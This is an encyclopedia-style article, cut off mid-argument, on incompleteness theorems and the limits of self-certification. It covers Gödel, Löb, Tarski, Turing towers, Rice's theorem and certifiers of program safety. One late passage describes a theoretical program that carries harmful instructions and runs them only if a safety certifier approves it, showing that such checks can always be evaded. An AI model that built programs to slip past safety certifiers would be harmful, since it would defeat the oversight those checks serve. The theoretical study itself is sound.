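# Self-trust incompleteness theorems and systems that certify their own outputs

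## What it means for a system to certify its own outputs

Self-trust incompleteness theorems are results in mathematical logic and computer science about how far a system can establish its own reliability. The best known is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, and others are due to Martin Löb, Alan Turing and Henry Rice. Roughly, they state that a system expressive enough to describe its own workings cannot fully guarantee its own correctness, except where the guarantee is trivial or the matter was already settled. The name is much newer than these results. Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, uses it in Reflexive Reality's self-published essay *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* for a theorem about computer procedures that check themselves, but it fits the older results too.

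The classic theorems are about formal theories and computer programs, but some recent writers also apply them to AI systems and institutions. Whether that works depends a good deal on what "certify" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

### A program that prints theorems

A computer program can print statements about whole numbers by searching for proofs. It goes through every finite text in order, shortest first, and checks whether each is a correct proof from a fixed set of axioms. When it finds a proof, it prints the last line. It eventually prints 2 + 2 = 4 and, much later, that there is no largest prime. Anyone relying on this program will want to know whether everything it prints will be true, but they cannot confirm this by reading the output, because the output never ends.

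There are four things one could reasonably ask for instead:

1. a proof, by the program's own rules, that it will never print a contradiction;
2. a proof, by the program's own rules, that whatever it prints is true;
3. a procedure that decides correctly, for every program anyone might submit, whether that program is reliable;
4. evidence for one printed line, say the one about primes, that somebody can check.

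These forms of certification differ in how much they cover. Evidence for a single line covers only that line. A proof that the printer never contradicts itself covers infinitely many outputs of one program, and the all-purpose procedure has to cover every program, including itself. Gödel's second theorem concerns the proof of non-contradiction, Löb's theorem concerns the proof of truth, and Turing's and Rice's theorems concern the all-purpose procedure. None of these theorems rules out evidence for individual lines.

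### Formal systems, consistency and soundness

The rules inside the printer make up a formal system, which has a fixed language, axioms, and rules of proof that let a computer check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes it as a theory with symbols for zero and "the next number after", defining equations for operations such as addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has some property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all numbers have it. PA contains infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express, but a computer can recognise each of them.

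A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. "PA proves P" means that such a list exists and ends in P. The phrase does not imply that PA thinks or intends anything.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Logicians usually pick one absurd sentence, such as 0 = 1, and call the system consistent if it does not prove that sentence. The two definitions are equivalent because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, gives a third equivalent definition, that there is at least one sentence the system does not prove.

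A system is sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, since one half of any contradiction is false, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, much as a witness can tell a false story without contradicting himself. The user of the printer wanted soundness, but mathematicians spent most of their effort trying to prove consistency, partly because they can state it without mentioning truth.

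### Sentences and programs as numbers

To ask whether PA can prove its own consistency, we first have to state the claim in the language of PA. That language describes only numbers, and consistency is a claim about proofs, so Gödel gave every text a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the symbol numbers 1, 2, 1. Using these as powers of the first three primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 gives the sentence back. A proof is a list of sentences, so we can encode a whole proof as one number in the same way. Any scheme works if a computer can both encode and decode with it.

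Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers, which PA can express. PA has a formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence that the second codes. Putting "there is a number such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate, written □, so □P means that P has a proof in the system. The usual consistency sentence for PA is the negation of □(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. This is a statement of arithmetic, like a statement about primes, and the printer will either eventually print it or never print it. Programs are also texts, so they have numbers too, and a program that accepts numbers as input can receive its own.

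The coding lets us give a proper example of a system that is consistent but unsound, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets as an exercise. The system is PA with one added axiom, "PA is inconsistent", written □(0 = 1). If PA is consistent, the new system is too, because a contradiction in it would yield a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the added axiom is then false. A printer running on this system would never contradict itself, but it would print a falsehood when it reached the new axiom.

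PA can express provability, but it has no formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so nobody can write "everything PA proves is true" as one sentence of PA. The nearest substitute is the reflection schema, the infinite collection of sentences "if □P, then P", one for each sentence P, where □P means that P is provable in PA. For example, one of them is "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable in PA, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA is sound, all of these sentences are true. The schema also includes PA's consistency statement as a special case. When P is 0 = 1, the sentence is "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1", and since PA refutes 0 = 1, this amounts to the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof in PA.

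### Certifiers, and the option of giving no answer

Unlike a proof, a certifier is a general procedure that takes a claim or program and approves it, rejects it or abstains. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) studies such certifiers for AI. In its main example, the certifier checks whether a program halts on every input and returns "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

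Three properties of certifiers matter in what follows. A certifier is sound if it approves only things that have a given property. It is total if it answers yes or no on every input, without abstaining or running forever. It is exact if it approves everything that has the property and nothing that lacks it. Certifiers with some of these properties are easy to build. The ones below all address a simpler question, whether a given program stops on input 0.

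| Procedure | Sound | Total | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "don't know" every time | yes | no | no |
| Approves every program | no | yes | no |
| Runs the program for 1,000 steps, approves if it has stopped, otherwise abstains | yes | no | no |
| Runs the program for 1,000 steps, approves if it has stopped, otherwise rejects | yes | yes | no |
| Runs the program until it stops, then approves | yes | no | yes |

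The procedure that rejects after 1,000 steps looks better in the table than it would in use, because all its approvals are correct but it rejects any program that would have stopped at step 1,001. Panigrahy and Sharan would not count it as accurate, because they require an accurate system to make no false approvals or rejections and to abstain where it has no correct answer to give. The procedure that runs the program and waits approves exactly the programs that stop, but it never gives an answer on the others. No row has a yes in all three columns, and Turing proved that no procedure can.

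Sound certifiers are easy to build if they are allowed to abstain, since a procedure that never answers is sound. Soundness alone is therefore a weak recommendation, and a useful description of a certifier must also include its coverage, the set of claims on which it reaches a correct verdict.

Attaching a certificate to a single output avoids most of this. A certificate is evidence for that output that a simpler procedure, the checker, can test. For example, if a program announces that 8,051 is not prime and attaches the numbers 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the claim, even if the program is full of errors. For the theorem printer, the certificate for a line is the proof that ends in it. A user who checks that proof no longer has to trust the printer, only the checker and the axioms. The check does not show that the axioms are true, because a proof from false axioms can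 also pass.

### Being reliable, proving it, and being trusted

A system can be reliable without being able to prove that it is, and it can have either property without anyone having good reason to believe that it does. Many imprecise claims about self-certification come from confusing a system's reliability, its ability to prove that reliability, and our reasons for believing in either.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish accuracy, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude of a group of people. A group trusts a system if its members assume that the system is accurate. People may fail to trust an accurate system because nobody has the theory or test data to establish its accuracy, or trust an inaccurate one because their tests were incomplete or their assumptions wrong. The definition of trust does not depend on where the assumption of accuracy came from or whether it is reasonable,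 so an outsider who is *justified* in relying on a system has more than trust in this sense.

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency sentence. An inconsistent system does prove its own, because it proves everything. *The Unprovability of Consistency* concludes that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to think the theory is consistent. If a machine that prints theorems is at least as strong as PA and prints its own consistency sentence, then by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

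Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks that critics who call such a proof empty misunderstand its purpose. On his account, establishing a system's consistency "within" that system takes two steps. The first is to give an ordinary mathematical argument that no contradiction can arise, one that would have to fail if the system were inconsistent. The second is to formalise that argument inside the system, to check that it uses no outside assumptions. He says this also provides a finite object that anyone can test, so a person who previously had to trust infinitely many derivations needs to check only one.

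These two positions are less opposed than they look. The textbook's claim is about the bare fact that a certain sentence is a theorem, which is indeed worthless as evidence. Artemov's claim is about an argument that a person reads and finds convincing. Such an argument can be worth something, but its value depends on the reader's own assessment of it, and a reader who doubts the axioms of PA will get little reassurance from reasoning that depends on them.

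### Hilbert's wish and Gödel's answer

The question arose in the 1920s with David Hilbert, who wanted to end doubts about the use of infinity in mathematics. He proposed to write out classical mathematics as formal systems and then prove those systems consistent. According to *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026), the primary aim was to do this using only "finitary" methods, meaning elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, of a kind no sceptic would dispute. Paul Bernays, Wilhelm Ackermann, John von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand worked on the project.

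Hilbert wanted a weak, uncontroversial part of mathematics to prove the consistency of the rest, which is not strictly the same as asking a strong system to certify itself. But the whole system proves everything its weak part proves, so if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no fragment of it can prove set theory consistent either. A stronger theory might, but that would hardly reassure someone who already doubts set theory.

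Gödel was working within this programme, trying to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, when he obtained his incompleteness theorems (Zach 2006). The usual verdict, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, is that Gödel's work shows the programme cannot succeed. Hilbert's school nevertheless carried on with consistency proofs for decades, and Gödel himself pursued a modified version of the programme in a 1958 paper, as Mackereth (2024) points out in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*. Artemov adds that Gödel cautioned in the 1931 paper itself against overreading the second theorem, and that it was von Neumann who promoted the sweeping interpretation.

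There are currently four views about what the theorems mean for self-certification. Spivack holds that no machine or institution can be the final judge of its own correctness, and Reflexive Reality's *Research Abstracts* extend this claim to systems that approve their own upgrades. Others reply that the theorems are about formal systems and computations, which courts and regulators resemble only by analogy. A set of Nottingham lecture notes, *Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, makes the same general complaint about people who read proofs of God's existence into Gödel. A third view, from work on self-modifying AI, is that reasoning agents can get by with a weaker form of self-trust than the reflection schema. In that field, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 the "Löbian obstacle" to an agent's verifying its own improvements, which *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of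 self-referential AI* explains. Artemov defends the fourth view, that a system can certify its outputs one at a time by a uniform method. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) reports his argument that PA proves its own consistency in this way.

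## What a formal system can prove about its own reliability

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system containing enough elementary arithmetic does not prove its own consistency sentence. For Peano arithmetic (PA), this sentence is the negation of □(0 = 1).

Of the three hypotheses, the easiest to miss is in the words "formal system", which require that a computer can recognise the axioms. Without that requirement, we could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting system would prove every arithmetical truth, but we would have no general way to check whether a given text was a proof in it. As for "enough arithmetic", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the standard proofs need the basic rules for addition and multiplication, plus induction for simple properties. PA has far more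 than that, and so does set theory, once we translate arithmetic into it. The theorem does not apply to some very weak systems, such as the "self-justifying" logics of Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, or to some unusual ways of expressing provability.

Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. The first detailed proof appeared in 1939, in a textbook by Hilbert and Bernays, whose programme the theorem had damaged. The shortest proof now uses a later theorem by Martin Löb, which is also more informative than Gödel's.

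### Three conditions on provability

The proofs use little about PA beyond three facts about its provability predicate. Löb distilled these from the longer list in the 1939 textbook. In the formulas below, → means "if … then".

- **D1.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. Whenever PA has a proof of a sentence, it also has a proof that the sentence is provable.
- **D2.** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Within PA one can show that if "if P, then Q" and P are both provable, Q is provable too.
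- **D3.** PA proves □P → □□P. Within PA one can show that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable.

D1 holds because checking a proof is a calculation. If P has a proof with code number n, PA can verify step by step that n codes a proof of P, and so PA can prove that such a number exists. D2 holds because a proof of P → Q followed by a proof of P becomes a proof of Q when Q is added as the last line, and PA can describe this operation on texts. D3 is harder because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this would take a dozen tedious pages and omits it.

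None of these conditions gives us P → □P. D1 applies only after PA has proved P, and a sentence that is merely true or assumed may have no proof in PA. They also don't give us □P → P, the reflection schema. Löb's theorem settles whether PA proves any instances of that schema.

### A sentence about its own provability

Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own *provability*. Neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction, since the sentence is true if PA proves it and false if not. Löb (1955) showed in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that PA does prove such a sentence. The journal's referee, who was Henkin himself according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noticed that Löb's method established something more general.

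The general result, now known as Löb's theorem, is that for any sentence P, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". It may seem that a sentence of arithmetic could not refer to itself in this way, but the coding of texts as numbers makes it possible. Consider this formula, which has a blank marked x:

*If formula number x, with the numeral for x put in its blank, is provable, then P.*

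The formula has a code number, say f. Putting the numeral for f in the blank gives a sentence that begins "if formula number f, with the numeral for f put in its blank, is provable". Formula number f with that numeral in its blank is the sentence we have just written. So this sentence is true exactly when "if this sentence is provable, then P" is true, and it can serve as L. Filling in a blank is a mechanical operation that PA can describe, so PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. The same method works for any formula with one blank, a fact logicians call the diagonal lemma.

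### The proof of Löb's theorem

Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | how we built L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | line 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | the assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | lines 6 and 7 |
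| 9 | L | line 8, since L is equivalent to □L → P |
| 10 | □L | line 9 and D1 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines show, without using the assumption, that a proof of L would give us a proof of P, because anyone with a proof of L could also prove □L and then apply L. Line 7 uses the assumption to get from "P is provable" to P. Line 8 is then the sentence equivalent to L, so PA proves L. PA can then prove □L as well, and P follows.

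Readers often feel cheated by this argument, which resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses this version of the paradox to introduce Löb's proof. Löb had noted in his own paper that the same reasoning "proves" any sentence without using the word "not".

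The difference is in line 7. If we replace "provable" with "true", the step from "P is true" to P needs no further justification, so the argument proves everything. The step from "P is provable" to P does need justification, and the theorem covers only the case where PA proves "if P is provable, then P".

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Suppose that PA proves its own consistency sentence, the negation of □(0 = 1). Then PA also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because a conditional follows from the negation of its antecedent. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency sentence.

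Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that Löb's theorem is in effect Gödel's second theorem applied to PA with the negation of P as an extra axiom. Suppose PA proves □P → P. The enlarged system has "not P" as an axiom, so it proves "P is not provable in PA". P is unprovable in PA exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

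PA can reproduce these arguments as well. For every P it proves □(□P → P) → □P, the formal version of Löb's theorem. Taking P to be 0 = 1 gives "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that PA is consistent", so PA proves Gödel's second theorem about itself, but only in this conditional form. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the formal version of Löb's theorem, together with D1, D2 and ordinary propositional logic, yields every general law about provability expressible with □ and the logical connectives. The FormalizedFormalLogic project has proved Gödel's second theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

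### When a system can vouch for a sentence

The converse of Löb's theorem is easy to prove. If PA proves P, it also proves "if X, then P" for any sentence X, including □P. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that PA proves the reflection sentence "if □P, then P" if and only if it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system such as PA can trust its own proofs only in a trivial sense, since it proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it also proves S. For example, PA proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but it does so by proving 2 + 2 = 4. The first half of the sentence could be about anything, and the proof doesn't assume that PA's proofs are reliable. This result is stronger than a reader who knew only Gödel's theorem might expect, since that reader could hope that PA proves most of the reflection schema and fails only on contradictions and other oddities.

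One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (10 = 3 + 7, for instance). The computer search recorded in *Goldbach conjecture verification* had covered the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ by April 2012, and no one has found an exception. But Explaining Science (2019), in an update of November 2026, still lists the conjecture as unproved.

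Suppose a mathematician wants to show, in PA, that *if* PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. This is at least as hard as proving the conjecture in PA, because the eleven lines above would turn her proof into a proof of the conjecture itself. The task looks much easier because it seems to require only a modest confidence in PA and no new ideas about prime numbers.

This is odd because there is a good argument for the modest claim. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. PA can confirm this by trying all the smaller primes, so PA refutes the conjecture. If PA also proved it, PA would be inconsistent. Hence, if PA is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

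PA can carry out every step of this argument except the assumption that PA is consistent. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, then if it proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true", but it can't drop the consistency assumption unless it proves the conjecture itself. If PA is consistent, it also can't prove that any sentence, however absurd, has no proof in PA, because that would amount to proving PA consistent.

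### Why a system cannot state its own soundness

The claim "everything PA proves is true" has to be stated as an infinite reflection schema because PA cannot express it as one sentence. Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that, if PA is consistent, no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic lets PA prove "True(P) if and only if P" for every sentence P.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* uses Löb's theorem to show that PA, if consistent, has no formula True for which it proves True(P) ↔ P for every sentence P. If it had one, True would satisfy D1, because whenever PA proves P it would also prove True(P). D2 and D3 also follow from the equivalence. The proof of Löb's theorem assumes only these three conditions about □, so it would work for True as well. Since PA would prove True(P) → P for every P, it would then prove every P, including 0 = 1, by the same reasoning as in the Santa Claus argument.

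A second version of the theorem, about truth instead of proof, states that no formula of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give us a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

A formula of arithmetic can define "provable in PA", but none can define "true", so the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones. If PA is sound, it therefore leaves some truth unproved. Gödel first reached incompleteness by roughly this argument in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then worked hard to remove the notion of truth from it, because some of the philosophers around him in Vienna considered that notion suspect or even meaningless.

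Tarski's theorem allows arithmetical truth to be defined in a richer language, such as that of set theory. Set theory can then prove, as a single sentence, that every theorem of PA is true. But set theory cannot define truth for its own language, so stating its soundness in the same way requires a still richer language.

### Adding trust as an axiom

PA does not prove its own consistency, but someone who accepts PA already has reason to add its consistency as an axiom. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that a person who sees that some axioms are correct must also see that they are consistent, and so has an insight that cannot be derived from them.

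Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA gives a stronger system, PA₁. If PA is sound, the new axiom is true and PA₁ is sound as well. PA₁ proves the consistency of PA, which was the one step missing from the proof of the modest claim about Goldbach's conjecture, so it proves that claim too. But the new axiom is only about proofs in PA, and PA₁ has additional proofs that use the axiom. The consistency of PA₁ is therefore a different sentence, and by Gödel's theorem PA₁ does not prove it. Adding that sentence as another axiom gives PA₂, which does not prove its own consistency either.

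Adding the whole reflection schema for PA takes us further at each step. When P is □(0 = 1), the schema gives the sentence "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". The schema also implies that PA is consistent, and together these imply that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA₁. So PA with its reflection schema proves that PA₁ is consistent, which PA₁ itself cannot do. But as *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes, adding reflection to a consistent theory always produces a strictly stronger theory, which has an unproved reflection schema of its own.

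Adding a reflection schema to PA that covers the *enlarged* system, new axioms included, makes the system inconsistent. Let S be PA plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if P is provable in S, then P". The diagonal lemma lets us write these axioms even though they refer to S. Löb's theorem applies to S because a computer can recognise its axioms and it contains PA. Since S proves each of its own axioms, it follows by Löb's theorem that S proves every P, and so is inconsistent. Adding just the single axiom "this system, with this axiom included, is consistent" also makes the system inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

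A formal system can safely include the assumption that whatever a weaker system proves is true, provided that the weaker system is sound, but a system that includes this assumption about itself is inconsistent. Programs that act only on what they can prove face the same restriction when evaluating whether to replace themselves with an equally strong successor.

### Towers of theories

In 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens if we keep adding trust in the previous system forever. In Pakhomov and colleagues' modern description, the construction starts from PA, and each new stage adds the reflection schema for the stage before it. Stage ω comes after stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and combines all of them. It is still a formal system and does not prove its own consistency, so we can go on to ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond. Mathematicians call the numbers that label these stages ordinals.

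Turing found that if a sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture is true, some tower of this kind proves it by stage ω + 1. This only appears to get around Gödel's theorem.

A system's reflection schema refers to its axioms through a description of them, and the same axioms can have many descriptions. One description of the axioms of stage ω uses Goldbach's conjecture. For each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it includes the axioms of stage n if no even number up to n is an exception to the conjecture. If there is an exception, it includes the axioms of stage ω + 1 instead.

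If the conjecture is true, the unusual clause never applies, and the description picks out the ordinary stage ω. PA can also prove what would follow if the conjecture were false. Stage ω would then contain stage ω + 1, which proves that stage ω is consistent. Stage ω would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Since stage ω + 1 proves that stage ω is consistent, it also proves the conjecture.

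If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this is a valid proof of it in a system whose axioms are all true. But nobody can use the proof to find out whether the conjecture is true, because we must already know that it is to know that the description picks out the ordinary stage ω. Describing the axioms in this way for a false conjecture would also give a "proof" of it, from an inconsistent system. No single description works for all true sentences of this kind either, since that would give us a formal system of a kind that Gödel's theorem rules out.

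Turing conjectured that such towers could reach every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but also showed that it holds if each stage adds a slightly stronger schema called uniform reflection. Ordinary reflection applies to one sentence at a time, while uniform reflection covers all cases of a formula φ(x) together: "for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n)". Suppose φ(n) means "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA proves that each φ(n) is provable, because if n does not code such a proof, PA can confirm that, and if n does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Uniform reflection then gives "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

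Feferman's original argument needed towers of height up to the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found how many stages are needed if the stages can follow any ordering that a computer can calculate. The number depends on how often a sentence switches between "for every" and "there is". A true sentence that begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of these phrases needs at most ω^n + 1 stages, and for some true sentences with 2n blocks, ω^n stages are not enough. For example, the statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has the form "for every number there is a larger pair", so if it is true, some tower of height ω + 1 proves it.

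Most logicians probably agree, as Feferman did, that his theorem adds little to what a system can establish about itself.

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman stressed the limited epistemic significance of these results. His proof, like Turing's, encodes the truth of a sentence in the description of the tower. He also showed that some single, endless towers prove every truth of arithmetic, but later work found that even very powerful means of definition cannot specify one. Pakhomov and colleagues treat the theorem as essentially negative, because it means that the height of the tower needed to prove a sentence does not measure the sentence's strength. If the descriptions are natural and encode no such information, height does track strength, but no tower described this way proves every truth.

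### Two misreadings

A system's failure to prove its own consistency is no reason to think it unreliable. Gödel's second theorem assumes that the system is consistent, and it applies both to sound systems and to consistent but unsound ones. People sometimes mistakenly take the theorem to show that PA, or mathematics in general, is unreliable.

Gödel's theorem concerns only proofs in PA, so it leaves open whether PA's consistency can be proved by other means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusive argument for consistency, of the kind mathematicians ordinarily accept, is possible for many theories. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936, using induction along the ordinals up to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove this induction principle, but many mathematicians who are wary of set theory accept it. Whether Gentzen's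 proof reassures someone who doubts PA depends on whether they find the principle more evident than PA's axioms.

A system's proof of its own consistency would not settle whether it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency too. If someone found such a proof in PA, it would show that PA is inconsistent. It is therefore also a misreading to say that Gödel took away something valuable by ruling out such proofs.

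A system's proof of its own *inconsistency* is not decisive either. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system. This larger system proves the false statement that it is inconsistent, since its new axiom says PA contains a contradiction, and any contradiction in PA would also be one in the larger system.

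## What a procedure can decide about programs, including itself

Unlike a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a certifier doesn't have to prove its verdicts. It can use any method that a computer can carry out, such as running the program under test, comparing it with known programs, or feeding its text to a neural network. But the theorems of Turing and Rice imply that, for most questions about what programs do, no certifier is both total and exact, whatever method it uses.

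### A program that reverses the verdict

Suppose we have a certifier C for programs that test whether numbers are prime. C reads the text of any program, approves the program if it gives the right answer for every whole number, and rejects it otherwise. C is total, meaning it always halts with a verdict, and exact, meaning the verdict is always correct.

Take two ordinary programs. Program a tests for primes correctly, by trying all the smaller divisors. Program b answers "prime" to everything. We now write a program e that does the following with any number we give it:

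1. Run C on the text of e.
2. If C approves, do whatever b would do with the number.
3. If C rejects, do whatever a would do with the number.

If C approves e, then e calls every number prime, which makes it faulty. If C rejects e, then e tests for primes correctly. C is wrong about e in both cases, so no such certifier exists.

The argument needs C to be total, so that e gets past its first step and behaves like a or b, and exact, so that a wrong verdict on e is a contradiction. The property must be *nontrivial*, meaning some programs have it and others lack it, because otherwise we could not find both a and b. It must also be *extensional*, meaning it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. Program e has different text from a and is slower because it runs C first, but it is still a correct prime tester if it gives the same answers as a.

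The remaining premises are about e. It must be able to run C and do the opposite of what the verdict implies, so flipping the verdict must be computable. It must also be able to obtain its own text, which requires what logicians call a fixed point.

The trick that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem works for programs too. Consider this program, which has a blank in it:

*Let x be the text "(blank)". Put x into the blank in x, and call the result y. Run C on y. If C approves y, act like b. If C rejects y, act like a.*

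We start with a program that has a blank for a text x. The program constructs y by filling the blank in x with x itself, then performs some computation on y. We get e by filling the program's blank with the program's own text, blank included. When e runs, x is the unfilled program, so y is e, and e performs the computation on its own text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 states that for any computation we want a program to perform on its own text, some program performs it.

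Nothing here depends on prime numbers. For any nontrivial extensional property, we can choose one program that has it and another that lacks it, and the same three steps defeat C. Each premise matters, because a certifier can succeed when one of them fails:

| Premise that fails | A certifier that then succeeds |
|---|---|
| Totality | For "stops on input 0", run the program and approve it when it stops |
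| Exactness | Approve every program |
| Nontriviality | For a property that all programs have, approve every program |
| Extensionality | For "contains the word *while*", search the text |
| Computable flip and fixed point | If the programs under test have no loops or recursion, run each one on input 0 and look at the output |

### Turing's theorem and Rice's theorem

This general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Turing's halting theorem is the case where the property is "stops on input 0". Here, program a stops at once, b runs forever, and e stops exactly when C predicts that it won't.

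*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives a more common proof of Turing's theorem, in which the self-reference comes from using programs as inputs. If a computer could always decide whether a given program stops on a given input, we could write a program H that stops on input x exactly when program x does *not* stop on input x. H would then stop on its own text if and only if it did not stop on it, which is a contradiction.

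Many textbooks credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects examples. The credit is slightly imprecise, because Turing wrote about related questions, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, rather than about halting. Still, a method for solving either the printing problem or the halting problem would also give a method for solving the other. The name "halting problem" probably comes from Martin Davis's 1952 lectures.

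Rice's theorem also follows from Turing's. To find out whether some program p stops on input 0, we write a program t that first runs p on input 0, ignores the result, and then tests its own input for primality as a does. If p stops, t is a correct prime tester; otherwise t never answers. C's output on t would therefore tell us whether p stops, without our running either program. For example, if p searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one, a total and exact certifier for prime testers would settle the conjecture.

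Turing's theorem also implies that PA, if sound, can't settle every question of whether a program p stops on input 0. A computer can search through all proofs in PA for a proof that p stops on input 0 or a proof that it doesn't. If PA were sound and settled every such question, this search would be a total and exact certifier for halting, which Turing's theorem rules out. Poonen adds that a sound PA must leave infinitely many of these questions open, because a program could handle a finite number of exceptions by storing the right answers in a table.

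### Certifiers that may abstain

Practical verification tools often return "don't know", so we now let C abstain in this way too, provided that it always finishes. We change e so that it acts like b if C approves e, and like a if C rejects e or abstains.

If C approved e, then e would behave like b and lack the property. C is sound, so it does not approve e. But then e behaves like a and has the property. Every sound certifier that always finishes therefore fails to approve at least one program that has the property, and anyone with the certifier's text can write that program down.

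It matters that C always finishes. Consider a procedure that runs a program on input 0 and approves it if it stops. This procedure approves every program that stops on input 0, but it runs forever on the others. If we build e from it, e starts by running the procedure on e, which runs e, which runs the procedure on e again, and so on. So e never stops, and the procedure correctly never approves it.

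Panigrahy and Sharan apply the argument to safety, calling a program "harmful" if it ever enters one of a set of predefined states while running. This property is not quite extensional, since two programs can give the same outputs when only one passes through a harmful state. They therefore add the condition that the certifier itself enters no harmful states, because e runs the certifier and would otherwise be harmful for that reason alone. Given that condition, an accurate certifier that always finishes must leave some harmless program uncertified. That program contains instructions for doing harm but would carry them out only if the certifier certified it as harmless.

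### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan released their paper in September 2025, revised it in May 2026, and published it in the 2026 proceedings of FORC, a conference on responsible computing. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted by people to be accurate, and capable of *human-level reasoning* all at once. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. For a randomised system, accuracy covers every answer it might give.

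The main proof concerns the task of recognising "well-behaved" programs, those that stop on every input. For a given AI system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that they name Gödel_program, or G for short. It takes two inputs: a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A's run on P. G works as follows:

1. Check that T is a possible record of A's run on P. If it isn't, stop.
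2. If A's answer at the end of T is anything other than "well-behaved", return 0 and stop.
3. If the answer is "well-behaved", and P accepts inputs of this form, run P on the pair (P, T) and return the result with "Not" in front.

Suppose A is accurate. Then G stops on every input, because its checks always finish and it runs P only when A has certified that P stops on every input.

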